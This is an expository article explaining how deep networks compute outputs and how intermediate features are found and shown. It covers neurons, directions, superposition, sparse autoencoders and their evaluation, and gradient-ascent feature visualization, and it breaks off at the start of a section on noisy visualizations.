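# Explaining deep network outputs through intermediate feature representations

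## How a deep network computes an output, and what it means to explain one

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "zebra", through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Programmers choose the layout of the chain and the procedure for training it. Training then automatically adjusts the numbers used in the arithmetic over many examples, and nobody knows beforehand what calculation those numbers will produce. Engineers can therefore build a network that labels photographs or chest X-rays accurately without being able to say which properties of an image led to a given answer.

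Interpretability research tries to close this gap, and one family of methods looks for the explanation in the many numbers a network computes between input and output. Some of these numbers track properties of the input that a person might recognise, such as an edge, a patch of fur or a wheel. A property that the network represents in this way is an intermediate feature. Researchers try to find these features, show or name them, and measure what each one contributed to the output.

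### Neurons, weights and layers

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which is a small formula. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a further number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation.

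Suppose a neuron has two inputs, the brightness of two neighbouring pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Its weights are −1 for the left pixel and +1 for the right, and its bias is −0.2. If the left pixel is dark (0.1) and the right one bright (0.9), the total is 0.6, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If both pixels are at 0.5, the total is −0.2, which ReLU turns into zero. The neuron responds when brightness jumps from dark to light between the left and right pixels, so it is a crude detector of vertical edges.

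*Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes a deep network as a collection of such neurons arranged in a sequence of layers, where each layer takes the activations of the previous one as its input. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A neuron in a later layer can combine several edges into a corner or a texture, and a neuron in a still later layer can combine textures into something like an animal's flank. Without the nonlinear function, each layer would compute weighted sums of weighted sums, which are themselves weighted sums, so the whole network would be equivalent to a single layer. The nonlinear function is also a large part of why networks are hard to explain, because it makes the effect of changing one pixel depend on the values of the others.

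Training sets the network's weights. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error on the training examples, and the training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats both steps many times.

The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities add up to 1 and keep the order of the logits.

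### Grids, patches and tokens

Photographs and text need somewhat different network designs. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Sliding the edge detector described above over a photograph gives a grid of activations that are high wherever there is a dark-to-light edge and zero elsewhere. This grid is called a feature map. A convolutional layer computes many feature maps, one for each set of weights. Each map keeps the picture's spatial layout, so a high value in its top left corner means the detector responded to something in the top left of the photograph.

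The grid usually gets coarser with depth. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) modified several image classifiers, including GoogLeNet. The last convolutional layer in their version of GoogLeNet has 1,024 feature maps, each on a 14 × 14 grid. The network pools each map into a single number by combining its values over all positions. The logit for a class is a weighted sum of those 1,024 numbers, *S* = Σ *w<sub>k</sub>F<sub>k</sub>*, where *F<sub>k</sub>* is the pooled value of map *k* and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight that links map *k* to the class. Zhou and colleagues left out the bias because it made almost no difference to accuracy. Researchers often call a whole feature map a "neuron", as Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) do in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of methods for interpreting the insides of networks.

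The vision transformer drops most of this built-in geometry. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image of *H* × *W* pixels into *N* = *HW*/*P*² square patches of *P* × *P* pixels. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 × 16. The network converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second, learned vector that marks the patch's position. An operation called attention then updates each vector using information from all the others. The patches are needed because attention compares every position with every other. Single pixels would require about 2.5 billion comparisons per layer, while 196 patches require fewer than 40,000. An extra vector, the class token, belongs to no patch but collects information from the other vectors, and the final layer computes the logits from it.

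A language model works in much the same way on text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a running vector at each position then passes through all the layers, and each layer adds to it. A layer that receives the vector *h* outputs *h* + *a* + *m*, where *a* is what attention brings in from other positions and *m* is the output of a small network that works on each position separately. At the end, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the resulting probabilities determine which token comes next.

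An image classifier produces one output per photograph, while a language model's reply may consist of hundreds of outputs, one per token, each depending on those before it. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for tracing a language model's internal computation explain the choice of a single token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse.

In all three designs, every position in a layer, whether a grid cell, a patch or a token, has a list of activations, and researchers look for features in this list. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, use this shared structure to build a single method for convolutional networks and vision transformers. They also point out that attention in a transformer may have carried information in from a distant part of the image, so a high activation at one patch need not reflect anything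 in that patch.

### A zebra, a horse and three features

As an invented example, suppose that the last hidden layer of an image classifier has just three features, and that the classifier has to choose between "zebra" and "horse". The zebra is borrowed from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), who ask in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* how sensitive a network's "zebra" answer is to the presence of stripes. For one photograph, the numbers are as follows.

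| Feature | Activation for this photograph | Weight for "zebra" | Weight for "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2.0 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Horse-shaped body | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Grass | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations, as in the networks of Zhou and colleagues:

zebra logit = (1.2 × 2.0) + (0.8 × 1.5) + (0.6 × 1.0) = 4.2

horse logit = (−1.0 × 2.0) + (1.4 × 1.5) + (0.3 × 1.0) = 0.4

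Softmax turns these scores into a probability of about 98% for "zebra" and 2% for "horse". The activations are specific to this photograph, but the network uses the same weights for every photograph. Stripes have a negative weight for "horse", so they count against that answer. Grass has a positive weight for both animals, presumably because both often stood on grass in the training photographs.

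Even in this small example, anyone explaining the output has to choose between the logit and the probability. The logit reflects the evidence for one answer alone, while the probability also depends on the other answers' logits. If the horse logit rose from 0.4 to 3.4, the zebra logit would still be 4.2, but the probability of "zebra" would drop to about 69%. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) illustrates the difference with a photograph of elephants for which the classifier's top three answers are all elephant subspecies. Heatmaps, which mark the regions of the image that a method credits with the output, look much alike for the three logits. In the heatmaps for the probabilities, the ears stand out because they distinguish the subspecies. Montavon and colleagues explain the logit, as does much of the later work, but a person who asks "why a zebra and not a horse?" is asking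 how the two answers compare.

Unlike the features in the example, those in a real network do not come with names. A real network has something like a value of 2.0 for unit 147 and a list of weights attached to that unit, with no label such as "stripes". People assign the names afterwards, and different methods can produce different names. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents an automatic method for naming neurons, lists one neuron from an early layer of a standard image classifier that its own method labels "zebra" and a rival method labels "spots of the color white". Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no single label would fit them. Barez and colleagues also allow that a network may consistently represent some things for which people have no word.

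### What counts as an explanation

Anyone with access to a network can list its every weight and activation, which in one sense gives a complete account of any output. Räuker and colleagues note that such an account would be perfectly accurate but almost always impossible for a person to understand. The largest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained in 2020 had 632 million parameters. An explanation has to leave out nearly all of this detail, so its usefulness depends on which parts it includes.

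An explanation can cover a single output or the network's general behavior. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a medical classifier. A doctor may want to know why the network gave this patient a diagnosis, or why it gives that diagnosis to patients of a certain kind. Researchers call the first a local explanation and the second a global explanation. A feature can matter to the network in general without affecting a particular output. In the zebra example, the grass weight of 0.6 is a general fact about the network, but it doesn't help explain the output for a photograph of a zebra on bare sand, where the grass activation is zero.

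A network may also represent a property without using it. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to say whether a bar in an image was horizontal or vertical. The bars were randomly red or green, so colour did not help with the task, and the network classified every test image correctly. A simple classifier could still predict the colour from the network's hidden activations. A list of what this network represents would include colour, so it would be misleading as an explanation of the network's answers.

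*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, holds that an explanation of a network's internal mechanism is always relative to a particular behaviour and a particular range of examples. An account of how a classifier tells zebras from horses in daylight photographs may well fail for night-time ones, and it does not explain how the classifier recognises boats.

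Explanations also differ in when the work of explaining begins. A post-hoc explanation comes from analysing a network trained without regard to being explained. The alternative is to build the explanation in, for instance by forcing the network to pass everything through a layer of named concepts. Post-hoc methods work on networks already in use, but nothing in the network guarantees that the explanation is right. Building concepts in ties the explanation more firmly to the answer, but someone has to choose the concepts beforehand, and accuracy suffers if the list omits something the task needs, as Barez and colleagues note. The approaches can be combined, for example by training a network to be easier to study and then analysing it.

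An explanation must also specify what gets credit for the output. Many of the best-known methods credit the input directly, usually with a heatmap over the pixels. People can look at pixels, while neurons deep in a network are more abstract. Montavon and colleagues therefore define an explanation as the set of features that contributed to the decision, in a domain people can make sense of, such as an image or a text.

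But a heatmap shows only which part of an image mattered to the output. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) made heatmaps for three faces that an age-estimation network had placed in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and 60 or over. All three heatmaps highlighted the area around the eyes, so they didn't explain why the network's estimates differed. Tracing the estimates to features inside the network revealed the differences: large irises and round eyes for the child, more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs for the oldest person. The same paper reports that heatmaps for a bird classifier almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species, so the viewer has to guess whether colour, shape or texture mattered.

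So crediting intermediate features can explain something about an output that crediting pixels cannot. But unlike a heatmap, this kind of explanation depends on a person interpreting activations, and an interpretation such as "large irises" may be wrong.

A feature-based explanation of the zebra answer has to identify which quantities inside the network to treat as single units, or features, find out what each one responds to, and measure how much each contributed to this particular output. The second task is harder than it may appear. If the "grass" feature responds to anything green, the explanation is false even though the arithmetic above is correct. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into similar steps, which are breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do,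 and testing those hypotheses.

Explanations need testing because a false one can be convincing. Researchers distinguish faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the network computed, from plausibility, the degree to which it looks reasonable to a person. "It has stripes" is a plausible reason for "zebra" whether or not the network used the stripes. Finding out requires deriving a prediction from the explanation and testing it with an intervention. If the weights in the example are right, editing the stripes out of the photograph should lower the zebra logit and raise the horse logit. The change in the horse logit is a useful check because a merely plausible explanation would predict it correctly only by chance.

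Whether an explanation is useful is a separate question, and depends on who needs it and for what. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. For example, a ranger who counts zebras with automatic cameras would learn little from hearing that stripes raise the zebra score, but it would be useful to know that grass raises it too, because the count might then change with the seasons even if the herd stayed the same size.

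## What counts as a feature: single neurons, directions and learned dictionaries

In the zebra example, we assumed that one number in the network stands for stripes, another for body shape and another for grass. In a real network, the main candidates for features are single neurons, directions that combine many neurons, and the entries of a dictionary of directions that a separate network learns from the activations. Researchers began studying them in roughly that order, though some have recently gone back to neurons.

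### Single neurons

Single neurons are the obvious place to start because ReLU acts on each neuron's total input separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes that the network's design singles out in this way a privileged basis. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, have no privileged basis. An engineer could apply an invertible linear transformation to them and undo it in the next layer's weights, and the network would give exactly the same outputs, although each individual number in an embedding would now mean something else. With a ReLU between the two steps, the transformation would generally change the outputs.

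In image classifiers, researchers often found features by examining single neurons. Elhage and colleagues list neurons that detect curves, cars, and dog heads facing a particular way. But many neurons fit no single description, and researchers call these polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model they found one that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

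Such neurons make outputs harder to explain. If the cat-and-car neuron raised the logit for some answer, we could not tell from its activation whether a cat or a car was responsible. Elhage and colleagues add that neurons with a single clear meaning seem rare in large language models.

### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

A direction assigns a fixed weight to every neuron in a layer. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so a search over directions can also find any neuron that responds to a single concept.

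Some early evidence for treating directions as features came from word embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" therefore behaves like a direction for gender, even though no single entry in the vector stands for gender.

The linear representation hypothesis generalises this observation. It holds that a layer's activation vector *x* is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in the current input:

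*x* = *z*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z<sub>M</sub>a<sub>M</sub>*

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i* and *z<sub>i</sub>* is its strength. The strengths may depend on the input in complicated ways, but the activations must be linear in the strengths. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use the example of a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon. A good representation of it should contain features for tennis, each player, a championship match, England and a decisive victory. Their version of the hypothesis also requires that the strengths can be worked out from *x* alone, and that only a few of them are nonzero for any one input.

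The hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions is plausible because most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, and a neuron in the next layer can read off a direction with a single weighted sum. This doesn't prove the hypothesis, and some concepts seem to violate it.

### How two neurons can hold three features

If all feature directions had to be at right angles to each other, a layer with two neurons could hold only two features. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap.

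Suppose that two neurons hold three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Water | −0.5 | −0.87 |

(Some entries are negative, so no ReLU has been applied to these activations.) Both neurons are polysemantic, since each changes in response to more than one feature.

When an image contains only stripes, at strength 2, the activations are (2, 0). To recover a feature's strength, a later layer can take the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This gives 2 for stripes, −1 for wheels and −1 for water. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, leaving the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0.

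Now suppose stripes and wheels are both present at strength 1. The activations are (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87). The dot products are 0.5 for stripes, 0.5 for wheels and −1 for water, so after ReLU both features are recovered at half their true strength. Researchers call this interference. With all three features at strength 1, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and none of them can be recovered.

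Superposition works well only for rare features, because features in superposition interfere with each other when they occur together. Suppose there are three features, and each independently appears in 5% of inputs. When one is present, at least one of the other two is also present only about 10% of the time. If each appears in half of all inputs, this rises to 75%.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths *s* into fewer numbers, *h* = *Ws*, and then reconstruct the list as ReLU(*W*<sup>T</sup>*h* + *b*), where each column of the matrix *W* is a feature's direction and *b* is a bias. In one experiment, a network had to fit five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and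 dropped the other three. With five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions in a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never used superposition because they could not discard interference. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative bias allows it to remove small positive interference as well.

The experiment shows that superposition can happen, but the researchers generated the features themselves and so knew what to look for. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

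Superposition does not account for every polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this result using an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict perfectly when A occurs, but otherwise it can do no better than give three words equal probability. Its average cross-entropy loss, the measure used to train language models, is then ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always gives two words equal probability and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. In this case no direction could separate A from B, because the layer's activation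 is the same for both.

### Learning a dictionary

A layer has infinitely many directions, and most of them presumably mean nothing. One way to find a meaningful direction is to start with a concept and collect examples of it, as with "man" and "woman". This only finds concepts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a set of directions without labels, so that every activation vector is approximately a sum of just a few of them.

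An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how strongly each latent is active, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, these are:

*z* = ReLU(*W*<sub>e</sub>(*x* − *b*<sub>d</sub>) + *b*<sub>e</sub>)

*x̂* = *W*<sub>d</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>d</sub>

*W*<sub>e</sub> and *W*<sub>d</sub> are matrices of weights, and *b*<sub>e</sub> and *b*<sub>d</sub> are biases. Each latent has a row in the encoder matrix, which determines when it activates, and a column in the decoder matrix, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

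loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ|*z<sub>i</sub>*|

The squared distance between the original and the reconstruction keeps the dictionary accurate. The other term adds *λ* times the total latent activation, which keeps most latents at zero. The decoder directions are usually fixed at length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

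Bricken and colleagues applied this to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents, and studied the 4,096-latent dictionary in detail. Several of its latents each responded to a specific kind of text and had a matching effect on the model's output, but no single neuron behaved that way. This was the main evidence for treating dictionary latents, rather than neurons, as features.

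They deliberately chose a fairly weak method. Finding the exact best sparse description of a vector is computationally very hard, and the network surely does not do it. A stronger algorithm might therefore find features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the network's later layers could never extract.

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) write in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that SAEs have since become the default way to extract concepts from both vision and language models. In a vision transformer, the features an SAE finds depend on which vectors it is trained on. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) train one SAE on the vectors for individual patches and another on the vector for the whole image. The patch dictionary tends to pick up localised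 things such as a crosswalk or a car, while the image dictionary picks up whole scenes such as a street. They link the two dictionaries and use the image-level latents as a readable layer for classification.

Later designs mostly change how the SAE keeps latents at zero, partly because a penalty on activation also shrinks the latents that should be active. TopK keeps the *k* strongest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same limit across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and keeps the latent at zero unless its input exceeds that threshold. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents, which encourages the small dictionaries to hold general features and the larger dictionaries to add specific ones.

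Matrix factorisation is an alternative that needs no encoder. CRAFT, a method for image classifiers that Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes crops from images that the network assigns to one class and records a layer's activations in a table *A*, with a row for each crop and a column for each neuron. It then approximates *A* as the product of two smaller tables without negative entries, *A* ≈ *UV*. Each row of *V* is a direction, and *U* gives the strength of each direction in each crop. If a direction seems to mix several things, CRAFT can repeat the procedure in an earlier layer.

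A dictionary of this kind covers one class and usually has far fewer directions than the layer has neurons. A person can look through all of it, but it does not list everything the layer represents. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, treat SAEs and non-negative matrix factorisation as one family of methods and compare such dictionaries with single neurons in experiments on people.

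### Splitting, absorption and different answers from different runs

An SAE's training objective rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction but has no term for whether the latents are meaningful. The solution that scores best on this objective may not give each feature its own latent.

The difficulty already appears in the two-neuron example, where stripes and wheels at strength 1 gave the activations (0.5, 0.87), a vector of length 1. An SAE with separate latents for stripes and wheels would need both, for a penalty of 2*λ*. An SAE with a single latent for "stripes and wheels together" could reconstruct the same vector perfectly with a penalty of *λ*. The combined latent is useful if the two features often appear together, but it doesn't help with an image that has only one of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if the two always appeared together, no method based on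 reconstruction alone could tell that they were separate.

Feature splitting occurs when several specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one general latent in a smaller dictionary. For example, a latent for stripes might split into latents for zebra stripes, striped shirts and barcodes. It is unclear which dictionary contains the real feature, or whether there is a correct answer.

Feature absorption is more misleading, because a latent's label can look right and still have hidden exceptions. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a latent for words starting with the letter L alongside a more specific latent for the word "lion". The general latent may stay at zero on "lion", because the specific one already supplies the information and activating both would make the representation less sparse. Similarly, a "zebra"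 latent could absorb the stripes feature. An explanation of a zebra photograph would then show no contribution from the stripes latent, even though the network relied on stripes.

Paulo and Belrose tested whether two training runs produce the same latents. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights, and used a matching algorithm to pair up the latents. They counted a pair as shared if both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) With 131,000 latents on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. With 32,000 latents on a much smaller model, 42% were shared, and even after nine runs on that model, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

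The unshared latents were less interpretable on average, but many were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and had no close counterpart in the other run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful decomposition of the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They prove that larger dictionaries should recover more of one fixed list of features, starting with the most common, if the linear representation hypothesis holds in their strict form and the SAE has a suitable level of sparsity. They tested this on two models that turn a text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five of the larger sizes. Some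 broad features disappeared as dictionaries grew, as expected from the literature on splitting, but returned in still larger ones. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different text collections still shared 26% to 59% of their features.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A dictionary with 4,000 latents has room mainly for common features, while one with 131,000 also includes many rare ones, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between runs as dictionaries grew. The amount of training data matters too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one language model, the proportion of closely matching latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations almost as well as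 the reference, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

### Do sparse autoencoders beat random ones?

Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check a dictionary against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by building artificial data with known features and by comparing SAEs trained on real language models with partly random versions.

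The artificial data contained 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. Each SAE was set up to match the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. Korznikov and colleagues counted how many true features had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. They also measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

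In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common, which fits Peng and colleagues' prediction that common features come first. In the simpler version, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered just 3 out of 3,200 despite explaining about two thirds of the variance. TopK's success shows that the features were recoverable from the data and that the other SAEs converged to a different solution.

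To compare SAEs on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained them with one component fixed at, or held close to, its random starting values. The table gives average scores over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The probing score measures how well a single latent predicts a concept such as the sentiment of a text. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact while leaving others alone. For example, an edit might change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for the language Parisians speak remains French.

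| Version | What stays random | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions stay close to their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder weights, which largely determine when latents activate | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

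To measure interpretability, one language model wrote a description of each latent, and another used the description to guess which passages would activate that latent. Random guessing would score 0.5. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90, and the best partly random ones scored 0.87.

These results weaken the case for citing such scores as proof that an SAE found a model's real features. But the main comparison, in which random baselines match trained SAEs, uses whichever of the three baselines did best on each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across all the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

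The strongest baseline, the soft-frozen decoder, is also less random than its name implies, because training can turn each of its directions by up to about 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.02, but a direction that turns 37 degrees towards a feature can reach about 0.6 with it, so the decoder can still learn a lot. This baseline also has a fully trained encoder, and the interpretability test depends only on when latents activate, which the encoder determines. The frozen-encoder baseline, where the randomness directly affects when latents activate, did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

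The study shows that a dictionary can score well on the standard tests even when training has had little influence on its directions. Probing tests seem especially easy to pass, because among tens of thousands of latents a few will track almost any concept by luck. A latent with a convincing label and a good benchmark score therefore still needs its own evidence before anyone uses it to explain an output. The study does not show that trained SAEs are no better than chance, and Korznikov and colleagues describe it as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. The artificial data is also limited, because its features occur independently of each other, unlike stripes and grass.

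### The case for returning to neurons

Problems with SAEs have revived interest in neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons treated neurons unfairly. The small network that a transformer applies at each position computes neuron activations, then mixes them to produce its output. Earlier studies used this mixed output as the "neuron" baseline. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before mixing, which form a privileged basis, and needed about a hundredth as many units to account for the model's behaviour.

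The researchers tested grammatical agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They replaced the activations of all but a chosen set of neurons with average values and checked whether Llama 3.1 8B still preferred the right verb. With an improved method for ranking the neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, which is similar to the number of SAE latents needed. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, whereas an SAE always leaves some of the activation unexplained.

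This weakens the assumption that an explanation needs a learned dictionary, but it doesn't make polysemantic neurons easier to interpret. Two hundred neurons can fully determine a choice of verb even though many of them also respond to things unrelated to grammar.

### Concepts that do not fit on a line

A feature defined as a neuron, a direction or an SAE latent can only get stronger or weaker. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts have a more complex shape in a model's activations. For example, the days of the week lie around a loop in a language model's activations, with Sunday between Saturday and Monday. A single direction can only rank the days from low to high, so it can't capture this circular order. Colours, temperatures and years also form smooth curves or surfaces, which Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds.

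To find these shapes, Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one respect, such as the day mentioned, and plotted the activations in the few dimensions where they varied most. Choosing sentences this way makes a smooth pattern easier to find, so the plots alone would be weak evidence that the model uses it. They therefore also moved the activations gradually from one value to the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

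An SAE can represent such a shape in more than one way. A loop fits in a plane, so the same two latents (or a few more, since latents cannot be negative) could describe every point on it. Alternatively, each latent could cover a small stretch of the loop. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE, which mostly did something in between, spreading each concept over many more latents than the number of dimensions it needed, with some redundancy among them. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that activate every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that carry information about the decade. An answer that depends on the year 1987 might therefore depend partly on a latent for years ending in 7 and partly on a latent for the 1980s, with no latent for 1987 itself.

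This could explain part of the disagreement between training runs, because two SAEs can tile the same loop with different latents and both describe the activations correctly. It would also explain why adjusting a single latent often has erratic effects, because the change pushes the activations off the curve instead of along it. Peng and colleagues' fixed list of features may still be a good description of concepts that are either present or absent, such as whether a text mentions tennis.

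If Bhalla and colleagues are right, a curved concept has to be explained by a group of latents, which must first be identified. Comparing the latents' directions did not work well, because latents that cover different parts of the same curve can point in quite different directions. Checking which latents activate together and which rarely do worked better. This method recovered the groups for temperature and colour without labels, and it also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still regard it as a workaround, because latents that contribute to several concepts blur the boundaries between groups.

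## Showing a feature: synthesized pictures and example images

People guess what a unit (a neuron, a direction or an SAE latent) stands for by looking at what activates it. They can search a dataset for the images that activate the unit most, or synthesize a new image that activates it strongly. Researchers call the second approach feature visualization.

### Top-activating examples

To find top-activating examples, a researcher runs every image in a dataset through the network, records the unit's activation for each, and looks at the images with the highest values, often the top nine. A feature map is a grid of activations, so the researcher ranks images by the grid's mean or maximum.

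These images are real photographs, but each photograph contains many things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top images would probably show birds, so they would also contain beaks, claws and blue sky, and it would be hard to tell that the unit was responding to the feathers. Many automatic methods for naming features start from a unit's top images.

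### Synthesizing an image by gradient ascent

Training adjusts a network's weights. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of an image instead. If *f*(*x*) is the unit's activation for an image *x*, the aim is to find

*x*\* = argmax<sub>*x*</sub> *f*(*x*)

The usual method is gradient ascent, also known in this setting as activation maximization. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update rule as

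*x* ← *x* + *η* ∂*f*/∂*x*

The gradient ∂*f*/∂*x* gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and *η* is the step size. The program starts with random noise, calculates the gradient by backpropagation, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. It repeats the last two steps hundreds or thousands of times.

Take the earlier two-pixel edge detector, whose activation is ReLU(right − left − 0.2). If the left pixel starts at 0.4 and the right at 0.7, the activation is 0.1. The gradient is −1 for the left pixel and +1 for the right, so with steps of 0.1 the pixels move to 0.3 and 0.8, then 0.2 and 0.9, and so on. They stop at 0 and 1, the limits of the brightness scale, where the activation is 0.8. The synthesized picture is a black pixel next to a white one, which is a fair portrait of the detector. (If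 both pixels started at 0.5, the ReLU would output zero and the gradient would be zero too. The picture would then never change, unless the researcher maximised the total before the ReLU.)

In a deep network the gradient changes at every step, and the process may end at a local maximum that depends on the starting noise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists other quantities to maximise: a neuron at one position, a whole feature map, all the squared activations of a layer, and the logit or probability of a class. It reports better pictures from logits than from probabilities, possibly because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the logits of the other classes. The method works equally well for learned dictionaries, and *SALVE* (2025) applies it to SAE latents.

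### Why the first results look like noise

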